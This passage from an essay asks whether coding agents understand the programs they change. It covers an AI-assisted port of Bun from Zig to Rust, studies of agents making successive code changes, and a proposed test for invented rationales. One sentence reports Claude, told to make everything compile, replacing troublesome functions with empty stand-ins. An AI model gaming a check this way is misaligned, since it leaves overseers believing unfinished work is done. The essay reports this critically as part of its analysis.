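3. One session translated each of the 1,448 files, while at least two others looked for errors in the translation.
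4. Up to 64 sessions at a time fixed about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler reported.
5. Claude kept fixing failures until the new version passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The tests are in TypeScript, so they work whichever language Bun itself is written in.

The second step is the best evidence of structural comprehension here. How long data must last often isn't stated in the Zig code, so a reader has to work it out by following the data from function to function. But Sumner doesn't report how often Claude got this right before the reviewers, the compiler and the tests corrected it. The port shows what Claude could do together with these checks, which is more than it could do by reading alone.

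The new version introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. For example, Zig's `assert` always evaluates the expression inside it, whereas Rust drops everything inside a `debug_assert!` from the version that users receive. One such expression also added a file to a list that Bun's development server needed, so the released program stopped adding it. A translator who goes by appearance would make this kind of mistake, though a human translator could easily make it too. Nineteen is a small number for a program of this size, but it includes only the faults found so far.

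One objection is that the task was easy because the old version supplied all the right answers. Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks this undersells the achievement, since AI can now produce very complex software for anyone who can build the checks and give proper direction. He is right about the engineering, but the objection holds under the purpose standard because a port doesn't require anyone to recover the reasons for the code. A translator who rewrites `price * 0.9` in Rust preserves the 10% reduction without having heard of the promise. Sumner wanted that kind of translation, with as few changes in behaviour as possible.

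He also knew the reasons himself. He had written the original program, read much of the output and changed the instructions when the work went wrong. At one point Claude was asked to get everything to compile, and it replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. In Naur's terms, Bun never died, because the person who had its theory was in charge throughout.

### Changing unfamiliar code

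A request for new behaviour is harder to satisfy by translation, because the old program doesn't contain the answer. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. The median project had 1,744 lines, so many were roughly the size discussed here. The researchers gave five coding systems, each with two different models, a short instruction for each change and checked the results with hidden tests.

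For the second and third changes in each sequence, the researchers ran every system twice, once on code containing the developers' earlier changes and once on code containing the system's own earlier changes. On the developers' code, the best combination got 56% of these changes right, or 44.5% if the tests for earlier changes also had to pass. The table shows the stricter measure, averaged over all ten combinations.

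| State of the agent's own code beforehand | Cases | Success on developers' code | Success on the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| Both together | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The 1.9% is low partly because success was defined to include repairing old failures that nobody had mentioned to the agent. But on the same cases, agents also made the new change itself 7.6 percentage points less often than they did on the developers' code.

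Naur would predict that changes by someone without the theory make later changes harder, even if each one works at the time. The middle row shows no sign of this. Agents did as well on their own code as on the developers', provided their own code had passed the earlier tests. However, the comparison covers only one or two earlier changes, while Naur's compiler decayed over ten years.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models longer sequences of requests, using 280 chains of 20 requests each from 140 Python projects. Every request began a fresh conversation, the condition that worries Goedecke. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains.

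That contrast is less dramatic than it looks. An agent with an independent 5% chance of failing each request would complete all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>). In fact, 39% of chains had no failure along the way, and including those where agents had repaired earlier damage by the end brings the figure to 51%. It is more revealing that a request failed about twice as often when the code beneath it was already broken, and that the agents usually didn't notice the problem. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished work was correct, they were right 53% of the time. Some of the hidden tests may check details that a reviewer would reasonably overlook, but a model that understood both the code and the request should do much better than that.

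Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, tried to separate understanding code from editing it. On most of their artificial tasks, agents stayed nearly perfect as the programs grew, because they could search the code or write a script to make the edits. So the researchers designed a task that is harder to script. The agent gets two classes that share some logic, and has to move the shared parts into one place while preserving every difference. Given two shops' versions of `apply_discount`, for example, it would have to notice that one uses `>` and the other `>=`. Accuracy fell as the classes grew, although the edits stayed small. The agents relied too much on names and struggled with single-line differences, much like the models that summarised mutated programs.

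The same researchers also examined agents' records on real software repairs. Success had a correlation of −0.20 with the number of times an agent read or analysed code, and −0.16 with the number of lines it edited. Both correlations are weak, and an agent that is failing for some other reason may keep rereading the code, so this adds little to the experiment's evidence.

Models in general seem to have trouble changing a program without breaking what used to work. *SWE-CI* (2026) reports that 20 models from eight providers had particular trouble with this over long periods of development. None of these studies gave the same work to human newcomers, so they can't show whether the models did worse than people would with the same information.

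### Asking for reasons the model can't see

Hidden tests measure behaviour, so an agent could pass them all without knowing why anyone wanted the change. To test whether a model knows the purpose, a researcher can ask it about decisions whose reasons someone recorded, and withhold the record. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) found the goals of changes, the needs behind them and the alternatives scattered across bug reports, proposed changes and reviews. Its annotated collection covers 63 changes to five popular open-source projects. A model may have read those discussions in training, so a private project would be better.

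The test could work like this:

1. Collect decisions with a recorded reason, such as an email in which the shop promises a customer 10% off each item above the limit.
2. Remove the reason from everything the model will see, including comments, tests and notes on changes.
3. Have someone who doesn't know the answers mark which questions the remaining code can settle.
4. Ask the model all the questions, and tell it that "the code doesn't say" is an acceptable answer.
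5. Put the same questions to programmers who have never seen the project, with the same material.

The scoring has to discourage invention. Here is how it might treat four answers to "Why is the discount 10%?", where *c* is the penalty for a false reason:

| Answer | Assessment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The code doesn't say." | Correct about the limits of the code | 0 |
| "Perhaps to clear expensive stock, but nothing here confirms it." | A guess, presented as one | 0 |
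| "The shop chose 10% to protect its profit margin." | An invented reason, presented as fact | −*c* |
| "The shop promised this rate to a customer." | Right, but without any basis in the code | 1 |

If a model has a probability *p* of being right when it states a reason as fact, and the penalty for being wrong is *c*, its expected score is *p* − *c*(1 − *p*). This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), which is one half for a penalty of 1 and three quarters for a penalty of 3. Suppose clearing stock, keeping a promise and matching a competitor seem equally likely reasons. With a penalty of 1, asserting one of them scores 1/3 − 2/3, or −1/3, on average, so admitting ignorance, which scores 0, is better. Without a penalty, the same guess would average +1/3, and the test would reward making up a reason. A right answer with no basis in the code needs checking, since it suggests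 that the model guessed correctly by luck or that the answer had leaked.

Some of the questions should be answerable from the code, because otherwise a model that always declined to answer would look ideal. For example, the code explains why an empty list of prices gives 0: the total starts at 0 and the loop never runs. The researcher should also report the share of unanswerable questions for which the model invented a reason, since a good average score could hide these failures.

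Finally, the researcher can restore the email and ask the model to stop higher-priced items from ending up cheaper than lower-priced ones. With a limit of 100, both of the changes described earlier would break the promise on some items. A model that could use the reason should notice this and might propose charging no more than 90 for any item priced at 100 or less. An item marked 105 would still cost 94.50, as promised, and no item with a lower marked price would cost more than that. The shop would lose some money on items marked between 90 and 100, so the model should also ask the manager whether that is acceptable.
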